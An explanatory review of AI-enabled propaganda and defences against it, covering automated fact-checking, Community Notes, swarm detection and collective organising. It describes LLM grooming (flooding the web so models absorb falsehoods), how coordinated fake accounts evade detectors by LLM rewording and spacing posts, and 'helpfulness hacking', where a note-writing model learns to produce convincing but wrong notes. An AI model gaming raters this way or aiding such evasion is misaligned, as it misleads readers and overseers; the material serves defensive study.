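# Automated fact-checking and AI coordination tools as defences against AI-enabled propaganda

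## The threat and the tools proposed against it

Researchers, companies and civic groups have proposed automated fact-checking and AI coordination tools as defences against AI-enabled propaganda. Automated fact-checking addresses false beliefs about the world by using software to find checkable claims, gather evidence, reach a verdict and explain it. Coordination tools are software that helps people find each other, agree on aims, negotiate or act together. They address the difficulty groups have in finding out what their members want and acting on it.

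Propaganda is persuasive political messaging, whether true or false. It is AI-enabled when someone uses AI to produce, target or spread it. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows that. A fabricated video of a rival candidate is both, while an accurate but one-sided advertisement is only propaganda and a neighbour's honest mistake about polling hours is only misinformation. The distinction matters for the tools because a fact-checker has little to correct when a message contains no false claim.

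A fact-checking or coordination tool succeeds only if it changes what people believe, share, agree on or win. It can score well in a laboratory and still fail if nobody sees its output or if those who see it carry on as before.

### What AI adds to propaganda

The most obvious change is that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and, with tools, search the web. It can write a passable post or article in seconds, and related systems produce pictures and video. LLMs also make propaganda cheaper to tailor, because an operator who once needed staff familiar with a town, a dialect or a religious community can now ask a model for a version that suits each.

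AI also changes how many people seem to be speaking. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article by 22 researchers in the journal *Science*, describe a kind of operation that they call a malicious AI swarm. It is a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
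3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human replies.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated a message on a schedule to push it up the rankings. Platforms caught them by looking for accounts whose behaviour was too similar to be independent. A swarm whose members write differently, post at different hours and remember past conversations would show much less of this similarity.

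Schroeder and colleagues worry most that swarms will produce synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement among accounts that only seem independent. The operator plants one narrative in several communities that have little contact with each other, words it to suit each community, and has the accounts like each other's posts. Readers see the same opinion from people who appear to have nothing in common and take this as a sign that most people hold it. The posts can create this impression without containing any false claims. Schroeder and colleagues expect citizens to revise their views based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. Agreement among many people is informative only when they judged separately, so a thousand accounts under one operator provide no more information than one account.

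As examples of what has already happened, Schroeder and colleagues cite invented news outlets, laboratory studies in which LLMs shifted deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images or recordings of real people) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that attract few human readers. They infer from this that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for AI models. This tactic, known as LLM grooming, involves flooding the web with false material so that models absorb or retrieve it.

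None of these cases meets the five-part definition of a swarm. The article presents one person running thousands of personas, and accounts testing millions of message variants on live audiences, as possibilities. It describes the harms to democracy as dependent on how platforms rank content and earn money, and mentions trends that might soften them, such as growing public distrust of unverified material. The components of a swarm exist, and people have used several of them in elections, but a complete swarm and its effect on the public are still forecasts.

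### The scale in 2016 and in 2026

The best-studied influence operation on social media predates generative AI. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in those users' feeds. They made a rough estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the vote.

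Most of those people saw very few Russian posts. One per cent of the respondents, about fifteen people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed carried about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to favour Donald Trump, were exposed to roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

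Eady and colleagues then looked for changes in each person's views over the campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and attitudes on eight policy issues, perceived polarisation or voting. Using a model, they estimated that the vote for Trump was 0.18 percentage points lower with actual exposure than with none, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

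The study is observational, so it cannot firmly establish cause. It covers only Twitter, and leaves out the hacking of political opponents' files and any loss of faith in elections that news of the operation may have caused. Schroeder and colleagues cite it as showing no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This slightly overstates the finding on turnout, because Eady and colleagues counted abstention only as part of a measure that also included switching to another candidate.

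Schroeder and colleagues argue that money, speed and the capacity for trial and error limited the human operators behind the 2016 Russian campaign, and that AI removes those limits. The data only partly support this reading. Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and cheaper text would not have changed that. Accounts that could join an unpersuaded community and win followers there might have. The case for alarm therefore rests more on AI's projected ability to infiltrate communities than on the volume of text it can produce.

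The clearest numbers so far come from advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads in the United States, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI in its first count in May 2026. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total at 220 videos and more than $137 million by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. After the midterm elections, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a figure from the journalism institute Poynter of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 sum, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups. Travis Ridout, who co-directs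 the Wesleyan project, attributed the partisan gap to Republicans' more favourable view of the technology.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, describes these totals as an undercount. More than 70% of the videos in the October count carried no disclosure. However, the totals include any ad made even partly with AI, so an ad that replaces stock footage with a synthetic handshake is counted alongside a deepfake. In an extreme case described by Rogelberg, Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad that showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, examined other clips in which fake footage showed Talarico reading real social media posts aloud.

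PolitiFact judged that AI did not play an outsized part in election misinformation in 2024, so the change in two years is steep. But the change is in what campaigns buy, and the spending totals do not show whether the ads influenced any voters. The ads also differ from a swarm of fake accounts. A declared candidate who posts a deepfake does so openly, so software that detects fake accounts would not flag it.

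### From fact-checkers to notes and chatbots

Professional fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who choose a public claim, test it against primary sources, interviews and data, and publish a verdict with the evidence. Many subscribe to the code of Poynter's International Fact-Checking Network, which requires them to disclose their funding, ownership and methods and to document each check so that others can repeat it (Poynter, *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, 2026).

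For years, such verdicts reached readers most directly through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta sent suspect posts to its fact-checking partners, who chose which to check. According to PolitiFact, one of the partners, when they rated a post false or misleading, Meta reduced its distribution and notified people who had shared it. The Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 fact-checking projects in the programme in early 2025, about a third of those active worldwide.

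In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. It turned to a version of Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users' ratings decide which notes appear. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the board that Meta funds to review its moderation objected that notes are not an adequate substitute, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work. The Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects, down from a peak of 464 in 2024.

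In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), Meta defends its notes by saying that on a given day it labels twice as many American posts with them as its old fact-checking programme did. Mantzarlis found that 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its system is young. Meta's figure and Mantzarlis's can both be true, since the additional notes may be on different claims from those AFP checked.

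X users have also begun to check claims with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies publicly when anyone tags it beneath a post. *Asking Grok* (2026) reports that people use it there mainly to request information and verify claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Half of Grok's replies arrived within 59 seconds. No one had written a Community Note, even an undisplayed one, on 84.4% of the posts, and Grok's answers outnumbered posts with a displayed note by about thirty to one. The sample excludes posts that nobody asked about, and the response times do not show whether the answers were accurate.

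### Why organising counts as a defence

Fact-checks, notes and chatbot answers address claims, whereas synthetic consensus distorts people's estimates of how many others agree with them. Those estimates often determine whether people act. Suppose that forty tenants all object to a rent increase. They face a collective-action problem, because the landlord will probably negotiate if they refuse together, but a tenant who refuses alone risks eviction. A tenant who reads a stream of comments from supposed neighbours who find the increase fair may stay quiet even though she still objects to it. Correcting a false claim about rents would not help her, but a meeting or a show of hands among people who know each other to be real would.

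Organised groups have other advantages against propaganda. They can communicate through membership lists, meetings and workplace representatives, which fake accounts cannot easily infiltrate and no platform's ranking controls. Groups that can withhold rent, labour or votes also have leverage, so they do not need to win an argument online to be heard.

Both sides of such a contest can use the same technology. Eady and colleagues recall that observers first credited social media with helping activists organise, in movements such as the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, and that governments then learned to use the platforms for their own ends.

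The most developed form of this kind of organising is collective bargaining, in which an employer negotiates pay and conditions with workers acting as a group, usually through a union. In the United States, a union typically collects signatures from employees and then wins a majority in a government-supervised secret ballot, after which the law requires the employer to negotiate in good faith. The union asks members what they want and bargains for it, and members commonly vote on the resulting agreement, which binds the employer for a fixed term. The union's bargaining power comes from the possibility of a strike, which costs the employer far more than one resignation would. Each stage depends on knowing accurately what colleagues think and how many will act together. Bargaining is also a demanding test of whether a coordination tool achieved anything, because it ends in a signed contract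 whose wages an outsider can check.

### Four positions on the tools

Supporters of AI correction argue that only machines can check and answer false claims at the speed and volume that other machines now produce them. Those who prefer to police behaviour argue that propaganda deceives people about who is speaking and how many speakers there are, so defenders should expose fake accounts and faked agreement rather than judge whether each statement is true. Advocates of coordination tools argue that people are harder to mislead, and better able to act on their conclusions, when they can count their own numbers, deliberate and bargain. Critics of all three approaches argue that propaganda succeeds because of how platforms earn money, what politicians gain from it and how little people trust institutions, and that none of these tools addresses those causes.

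## The case for correcting false claims with AI

Supporters of AI correction think false beliefs persist partly because good counter-evidence is scarce, slow to arrive and not written for the person who needs it. An AI system can assemble relevant evidence in seconds, for any number of people, and tailor it to each person's beliefs.

### A shortage of counter-evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, propose that the evidence used against conspiracy beliefs has been inadequate. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who hold the same theory may rely on quite different arguments. A general rebuttal misses most of those arguments, and a friend who tries to answer them soon runs out of facts. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs instead by the needs they meet, such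 as control, certainty or a sense of being unique. On that account, evidence should have little effect because believers want to believe.

In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, Rand gave the example of people who argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job because burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel. But steel does not have to melt for a building to fall. It loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, and the fires in the towers burned at such temperatures for more than an hour. This reply is short and easy to follow, but few people have it ready, and the believer's next argument will need an equally specific answer. When Costello and colleagues had an LLM supply the answers, belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

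Professional fact-checking is also in short supply. In Poynter's survey for 2025, 62% of fact-checking organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38% had cut staff during the year. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026 fact checkers report challenges* (2026) reports that three times as many outlets closed as opened in 2025. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that also builds AI tools, published about 640 fact-checks in 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. Its software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Most of those sentences need no checking, but they outnumber the fact-checks by so much that many false claims will never reach a journalist.

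*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025), a paper by academics and X staff, describes professional fact-checking as slow, limited in scale and distrusted by much of the public. The volunteers who write X's Community Notes may be easier to trust, but they still have to research and draft each note. The paper proposes that LLMs write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. It argues that readers' trust depends on who evaluates a note, not on who drafts it. If this is right, AI can extend notes to obscure claims that no volunteer would get to, while the public still decides which notes appear.

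### From a post to a correction

Automated fact-checking has six steps: spotting a checkable claim, matching it to earlier fact-checks, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict, writing an explanation and delivering it to readers. In 2026, during the US-Israel war with Iran, Full Fact asked several chatbots about a video that supposedly showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv but actually showed a fire near Glasgow Central Station. To see how the steps work, suppose a post carries this video with the caption "Tel Aviv tonight after Iran's missiles. Why is nobody showing this?"

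The software first looks for a claim, which Full Fact defines as the checkable part of a sentence. The caption's opening words can be checked, unlike its question, but the system has to restate them so that they make sense alone: "This video shows Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack." It also has to decide whether the claim deserves attention. Full Fact's software discards predictions, for example, because nobody can verify them yet. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a review of 199 papers, reports that LLMs sometimes mistake sarcasm or rhetorical questions for claims and invent details when they restate a post. Leaving out a detail can do as much damage. If the system dropped the video and kept "Iran has fired missiles at Israel", it would check a true statement and let the false post pass.

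False claims tend to come back, so the next step is claim matching, which compares the new claim with those that fact-checkers have already examined. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes one method, in which a language model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two sentences are judged similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. On its own, this method often confused different people or places, so Full Fact's engineers added software that recognises names and trained another model to predict whether a match was real. They have since added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples, so it is easier to adapt to new languages.

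The Glasgow video that Grok placed in Tel Aviv would still be hard to match. Full Fact also asked chatbots about a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia, and Grok placed that in Tel Aviv too. Posts could give both videos the same caption, but a fact-check of the Saudi fire would give the wrong origin for the Glasgow video, so the software would have to compare the footage as well as the words. Li and colleagues, who want to reuse approved notes on similar posts, warn that a badly matched note could undermine trust in the whole system.

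If no earlier check fits, the system has to retrieve evidence. It might break the claim into questions (where was this filmed, when did it first appear online, did anyone report a strike there?) and search for an answer to each. An earlier upload from Glasgow would settle the matter. But in the first hours after an event, there may be no reliable page to find. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) tested GPT-4 on claims from invented news stories. When given search results, it left fewer claims unjudged but got more of them wrong, partly because the results were irrelevant or poor. It tended to guess even when the search returned nothing.

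ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow video shows how convincing a retrieval error can look. It matched the video to footage from an Israeli news outlet in October 2024 and named the street in Tel Aviv where a residential building had supposedly burned. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT and supplied links to posts instead of the video files. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of ChatGPT. It also points to a wider weakness, since any checker given a link it cannot open has no footage to compare.

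The system then reaches a verdict. Researchers commonly allow four: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, which includes true statements that mislead by omitting context. The correct verdict on the Tel Aviv caption is "refuted". Grok's answer was wrong because it treated the missile attack as real. ChatGPT's answer would lead to the correct verdict for the wrong reason, because an ordinary fire in 2024 would also make the caption false. One of Google's Gemini models made a similar mistake by describing the video as old footage from October 2024. A test that scored only verdicts would mark the ChatGPT and Gemini answers as correct.

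A written explanation lets readers see such mistakes if it reflects the evidence and cites sources they can open. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for this kind of claim in X's own AI note-writing system. A model compares screenshots of the post, including frames from any video, with screenshots of the pages that the draft note cites. If the note states that the footage comes from somewhere else, a cited page must contain the same footage. Explanations can also introduce new errors. After Full Fact published a check about Zohran Mamdani, Grok corrected its original mistake about him but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

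Finally, the correction has to reach and convince people who saw the post. Someone who watched the video at breakfast and closed the app will miss a note that appears at noon, and people who do see the note may distrust whoever wrote it.

### From ClaimBuster to models that search the web

Researchers first automated these steps one at a time. ClaimBuster, a 2010s project, dealt only with spotting claims. It trained software on about 24,000 sentences from American presidential debates to separate statements worth checking from trivial facts and from sentences with no factual content. FEVER, a 2018 benchmark, tested retrieval and verdicts together by having systems check 185,000 claims against Wikipedia. Its false claims were altered versions of true sentences, so the claims bore little resemblance to those that journalists check.

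*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) replaced these artificial claims with 4,568 real ones that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators reconstructed each check as a series of questions and answers with sources from the web. They searched only for pages from before the claim, because a later page might report the fact-checkers' conclusion. Another annotator then judged the claim from the questions and answers alone, and if the verdicts differed, the annotation was redone. A system earns credit for a verdict only if its evidence is close enough to the annotators', so a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason should score nothing.

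AVeriTeC excludes claims that depend on pictures or video, so the Glasgow video would not have qualified. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a later competition that extended the approach to claims combining an image with text. To address cost, the 2025 AVeriTeC contest asked for efficient systems built only on openly available models, which a small newsroom might be able to run (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025).

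Developers used to train a separate model for each step of fact-checking on thousands of labelled examples. An LLM needs only written instructions to restate a claim, write search queries, read the results and draft an explanation. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports results on 500 AVeriTeC claims that suggest how much it helps to give an LLM evidence. GPT-4o on its own gave the correct verdict on 53% of them, while a fact-checking system that used GPT-4o with a store of web articles got 72%. Since 61% of the claims were false, a program that answered "refuted" every time would have beaten GPT-4o on its own. Developers have since released much stronger models, but even those need web search to check claims about events since their training.

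### Four ways to deliver a correction

AI tools for correction differ in who makes the final judgement and who sees the result. Tools for professional fact-checkers leave the judgement to journalists. Full Fact's staff never ask a model whether a claim is true, because they believe no model can answer reliably. Instead, they ask questions whose answers are in the text, such as who is claiming what, or whether two claims mean the same thing. People then investigate and write the article, and at least two senior colleagues review it, according to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*.

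Fact-checking with AI can correct a claim at its source. Full Fact's software once flagged a news story that misreported a study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which then issued a correction. Full Fact obtained 74 corrections and clarifications from politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others in 2025, 23% more than in 2024. That total covers all of its work and does not isolate what the software contributed.

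Answers on request, such as Grok's replies on X, go straight from the model to the public, but someone must doubt the claim enough to ask. Rand's group has set up accounts on Bluesky, a social network, that evaluate a post when a user tags them, and their public replies can also inform others who open the comments. Costello and colleagues suggest that search engines could respond to conspiracy-related searches with an accurate summary and invite the user to reply, which would reach people who had no doubts.

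Everyone who sees a post also sees any note displayed on it, whether or not they asked for one. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, with human raters still deciding which notes appear, and Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes had grown by 86% a year later. When users ask Grok whether a post is true, X treats this as a sign that the post may need a note and can pass it to the AI writers, so questions from a few users may lead to a correction that the whole audience sees.

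Debunking dialogues are conversations in which an AI answers a person's reasons for a false belief with evidence. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants described a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo in conversations that averaged 8.4 minutes. The model received their reasons in advance, with instructions to argue against the theory. It had no web search, which mattered little for theories that people have discussed for decades but would have left it unable to assess the Glasgow video.

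Dialogues tailor evidence to the believer more closely than other methods do, but they also demand more of the believer. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers will choose to talk to a chatbot. They suggest using games, incentives and school lessons to draw people in, and Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that some teachers already use the chatbot's public version in class. Rand suggests opening it on a phone during an argument with a friend and letting the friend question it directly.

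### What professional fact-checkers use AI for

Most professional fact-checkers now use AI, chiefly for work they do before reaching a verdict. In Poynter's survey, 53% of organisations had made AI tools part of their work in 2025, and another 28% had tested them without adopting them. Only 5% did not use AI, down from 20% in 2024. Organisations most often used AI for research and information gathering (77%), followed by translation (56%), while 37% used it to produce images, video or audio and 31% used it for writing or editing.

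Fact-checkers are using AI more, but they are no more willing to let it make the judgements. The share who expected AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years fell from 13% to 6%, while 73% expected it to play a supporting role. More than half named ethical or editorial concerns as a barrier, and nearly half named high costs. Over a third complained of poor support for languages other than English, which seriously limits a defence that is meant to work at any scale. Half had formal guidelines for AI, up from about a third in 2024, and 40% told readers when AI had played a significant part in a fact-check.

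Specialised tools reach fewer newsrooms than general chatbots do. Full Fact says more than 45 organisations in 30 countries have used its software. In its annual review, it counted 29 organisations in 14 countries during 2025, which is a better guide to current use. Late that year, it began offering the software to American newsrooms for the 2026 midterms, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network.

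The clearest sign that such software changes how fact-checkers work is a survey in Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*. Twelve of the fifteen organisations that responded said they could now check speeches live and publish soon afterwards, and seven of them had been unable to do so before. The sample is small, and the respondents were reporting to the organisation that supplied the tools, but they are unlikely to have misremembered whether they had started checking speeches live. This change does not show whether their audiences believed the results.

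### What the position requires

AI correction works as a defence only if its verdicts are accurate, arrive before most of the audience has moved on, are accepted by people in opposing political camps, and have lasting effects. Falling short on any one of these conditions limits what the others can achieve. Suppose a system is right about 90% of false posts, half of each post's audience sees the correction in time, half of those people accept it, and half of those who accept it still remember it a month later. Only about 11% of the audience ends up better informed, even though the system would do very well in a test of accuracy.

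The conditions also conflict. A system that answers quickly will make more mistakes about breaking news, because evidence is thinnest in the first hours, when a correction would do the most good. Readers can also accept corrections that are inaccurate. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model that learns from readers' ratings gets better at writing notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Human raters are supposed to catch such notes, but they are also the people the notes would be most likely to persuade.

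Costello and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of lasting effects, since their participants' beliefs stayed weaker for two months. But those participants had spent several minutes arguing about something they cared about. Most people who see the Glasgow video will spend only a few seconds on the correction, and may remember the flames for longer than they remember the correction.

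## The case for exposing fake accounts and faked agreement

Correcting a false claim does not remove the accounts that spread it. It also does nothing about fake accounts that only give opinions, such as invented neighbours who call a rent increase fair. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want defenders to focus on who is speaking and whether accounts that agree with each other are independent.

They also have a political reason. Anyone who labels or removes false claims has to decide what is true, and much of the public will distrust whoever gets that job. A rule against running a thousand accounts under invented names applies regardless of whether the message is true or which party it helps. The group still thinks truth can be established, and describes professional fact-checkers as very accurate. Two of its members, Pennycook and Rand, also worked on the experiments with debunking dialogues,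 so one can support both kinds of defence.

Supporters of exposing fake accounts and faked agreement expect attackers to adapt to every detector. They therefore aim to make large deceptions more expensive and more likely to be discovered, without promising to prevent them.

### How software spots coordinated accounts

Coordination detection looks for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Suppose two accounts each share one link a day, picked at random from the same 1,000 links. On any given day they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching. To match on exactly five days out of ten, they must match five times and differ five times, and there are 252 ways to choose the matching days. The probability is therefore

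252 × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.00000000000025,

or about 2.5 in 10 trillion. A platform would compare a great many pairs of accounts, which gives coincidences more chances to occur. But even a million accounts form only about 500 billion pairs, and the expected number of such matches among them is about one eighth. If the software finds one, the two accounts are probably not choosing their links independently, and a common operator is a natural suspect.

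An operator who knows how this detection works can easily avoid it. An LLM can find or write a different article making the same point for each account, and the accounts can post hours apart or leave out links. The number of matches then falls to roughly what chance would produce, usually none over ten days.

Real campaigners have no reason to hide in this way. Suppose a nurses' union on strike emails its members one link a day, and two nurses each share it on seven days out of ten. Both will share it on about half of all days (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the chance that they both do so on exactly five days out of ten is about 25%. Software that assumes random choices would treat this ordinary behaviour as nearly impossible and flag both nurses. The calculation can show that accounts are not independent, but that is also true of two strangers who follow the same union. *Optimal and heuristic strategies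 for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordination does not always come from manipulation, and that AI agents can fall into campaign-like patterns even without direct human control.

### A test with known fakes

Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform are fake, so they struggle to measure how many a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own fake channels to real data. They collected about a million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. They then inserted campaigns of five, ten or twenty invented channels into copies of these data. An LLM wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel in the style of a real one, and in most campaigns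 it added four posts a day promoting an invented story.

They then measured how often each detector ranked a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it was built to catch | Score | Change that defeats or weakens it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | All channels post the same text | 100% | An LLM rewords each post | 36–53% |
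| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 95–97% | Posts spread over six hours | 42–54% |
| Links | All share one link | 100% | No links | No better than guessing |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 100% | One vague post a day per channel | 87–94% |

The first three detectors fail against an operator who takes simple precautions. The fourth compares posts by meaning, much as Full Fact's claim matching does, and flags channels that devote an unusually large share of their posts to the same message. It still worked when an LLM reworded every post and when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

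Slower campaigns were much harder to find. Even a detector that scores 87% or 94% can flag more real channels than fake ones, because real channels greatly outnumber fake ones and some real channels closely resemble each other. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag about 17% of the real ones. With ten fake channels among 195 real ones, that means wrongly flagging about thirty channels to catch eight.

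Those errors were more common in some groups of channels than in others. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. When a different detector compared wording during the war with Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. These groups are small, so the exact rates mean little, but a plausible cause of the pattern is that channels look alike when they relay the same news agencies or echo the same government. A detector can therefore flag some political communities far more often than others, even if it doesn't assess whether their posts are true.

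When accounts post only once a day, each delivers a quarter as many messages for the operator. Schroeder and colleagues hope to impose this kind of limit, but a swarm could make up for it by adding accounts, which AI makes cheap. The models used to write the campaigns and compare meanings were both old by the time of the study, so newer tools could help either side.

Detectors that judge accounts by their network of followers and contacts have also become less effective. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), such detectors scored 60–70% against AI accounts that build human-like networks, compared with 85–95% on older collections of bots. The score combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts already vary their posting intervals and copy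 the language of genuine communities. Researchers have responded by combining signals. One system described in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) looks for fake reviewers who post at the same times and write in similar ways.

But many operators are still careless. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for agents that might share an operator. It looked for identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute periods, numbered variations on one name, and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of these signs. Nobody knows how many of those shared an operator, or how many better-disguised agents the search missed.

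### Audits, shields and simulated swarms

Schroeder and colleagues want detectors to scan live traffic continuously for clusters of related accounts and for many accounts suddenly adopting the same line. They doubt platforms will do this voluntarily. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures on which advertising revenue depends, and users cannot punish a platform for hosting fakes they don't recognise. They therefore propose legal requirements, with public audits so that outsiders can see whom the detectors flag. A platform that refused could lose its place in app stores or advertising markets.

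They are also wary of governments, which could use a badly written law to punish platforms they dislike. Politicians are often prolific sources of manipulation themselves, so they may not want to pass these rules. Some other proposals try to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms promote, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures for automated traffic.

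In an earlier draft, Schroeder and colleagues describe optional "AI shields", small programs in a browser or operating system that estimate how likely it is that a post comes from a swarm. The shield could label the post, briefly explain the warning, and let the user hide such posts or move them down the feed. The calculation would happen on the user's own device, so nobody else would learn what that person reads. Because the reader decides how to respond, a false alarm would do less harm than a mistaken ban. But a shield can only be as accurate as its detector, and one tuned to catch quiet campaigns might put a warning on thirty genuine channels. No trial has yet shown whether readers would install shields, or whether the warnings would change their minds about how many people hold a view.

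Shields could also send anonymous feedback to a shared warning system, though Schroeder and colleagues admit that a swarm could abuse this by reporting its opponents as fake. Something similar may already have happened on X. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that operators had used abusive replies to provoke the dissident Hui Bo into answering, then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but found that X had restricted his account and that several impostor accounts using his name and picture appeared in searches.

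Schroeder and colleagues suggest releasing AI agents into a simulated social network to prepare detectors for tactics that nobody has used yet. They think simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried this, building an imitation of their Telegram data in which an LLM ran 100 channels. Every detector failed there, including the one that compared meanings, because the channels simulating the public all ran on one model and reacted to the same news. By the detector's measure, they were about 40 times as similar to each other as real channels were. A detector adjusted to fit this simulation would be fitted to conditions that don't exist on the real network.

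However, as more people write with the help of AI, genuine posts could also become more alike, which would make campaigns harder to pick out. Detectors can also mistake people whom propaganda has persuaded for members of the campaign. In the simulation, when ordinary channels could see the campaign, some began repeating its story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them.

The riskiest proposal would have openly labelled AI agents post counter-messages where defenders have confirmed manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues accept this only under independent oversight, because a government could use the same agents to drown out dissent. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to collect evidence of campaigns across borders. The draft proposed United Nations backing for it, while the published article describes a looser network of universities, civic groups and international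 bodies. National regulators could act on the network's verified reports.

### What AI companies have caught

An AI company can sometimes spot a fake network that a platform cannot, because a hundred accounts that look unrelated on the platform may all be personas that one customer asked the company's model to create.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a commercial service selling political influence. The service used Claude to write posts and to decide when each fake account should comment on, like or re-share a real person's post, according to the account's political persona. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that the network had more than 100 fake accounts and reached tens of thousands of real ones. Of the operations exposed so far, this comes closest to a swarm. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026)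 described users who invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

Other operations took far more human labour. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement drafted a report claiming that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and other reports mentioned thousands of fake accounts. In October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but the operation went ahead without it. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. OpenAI found that the remaining YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each and that the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views.

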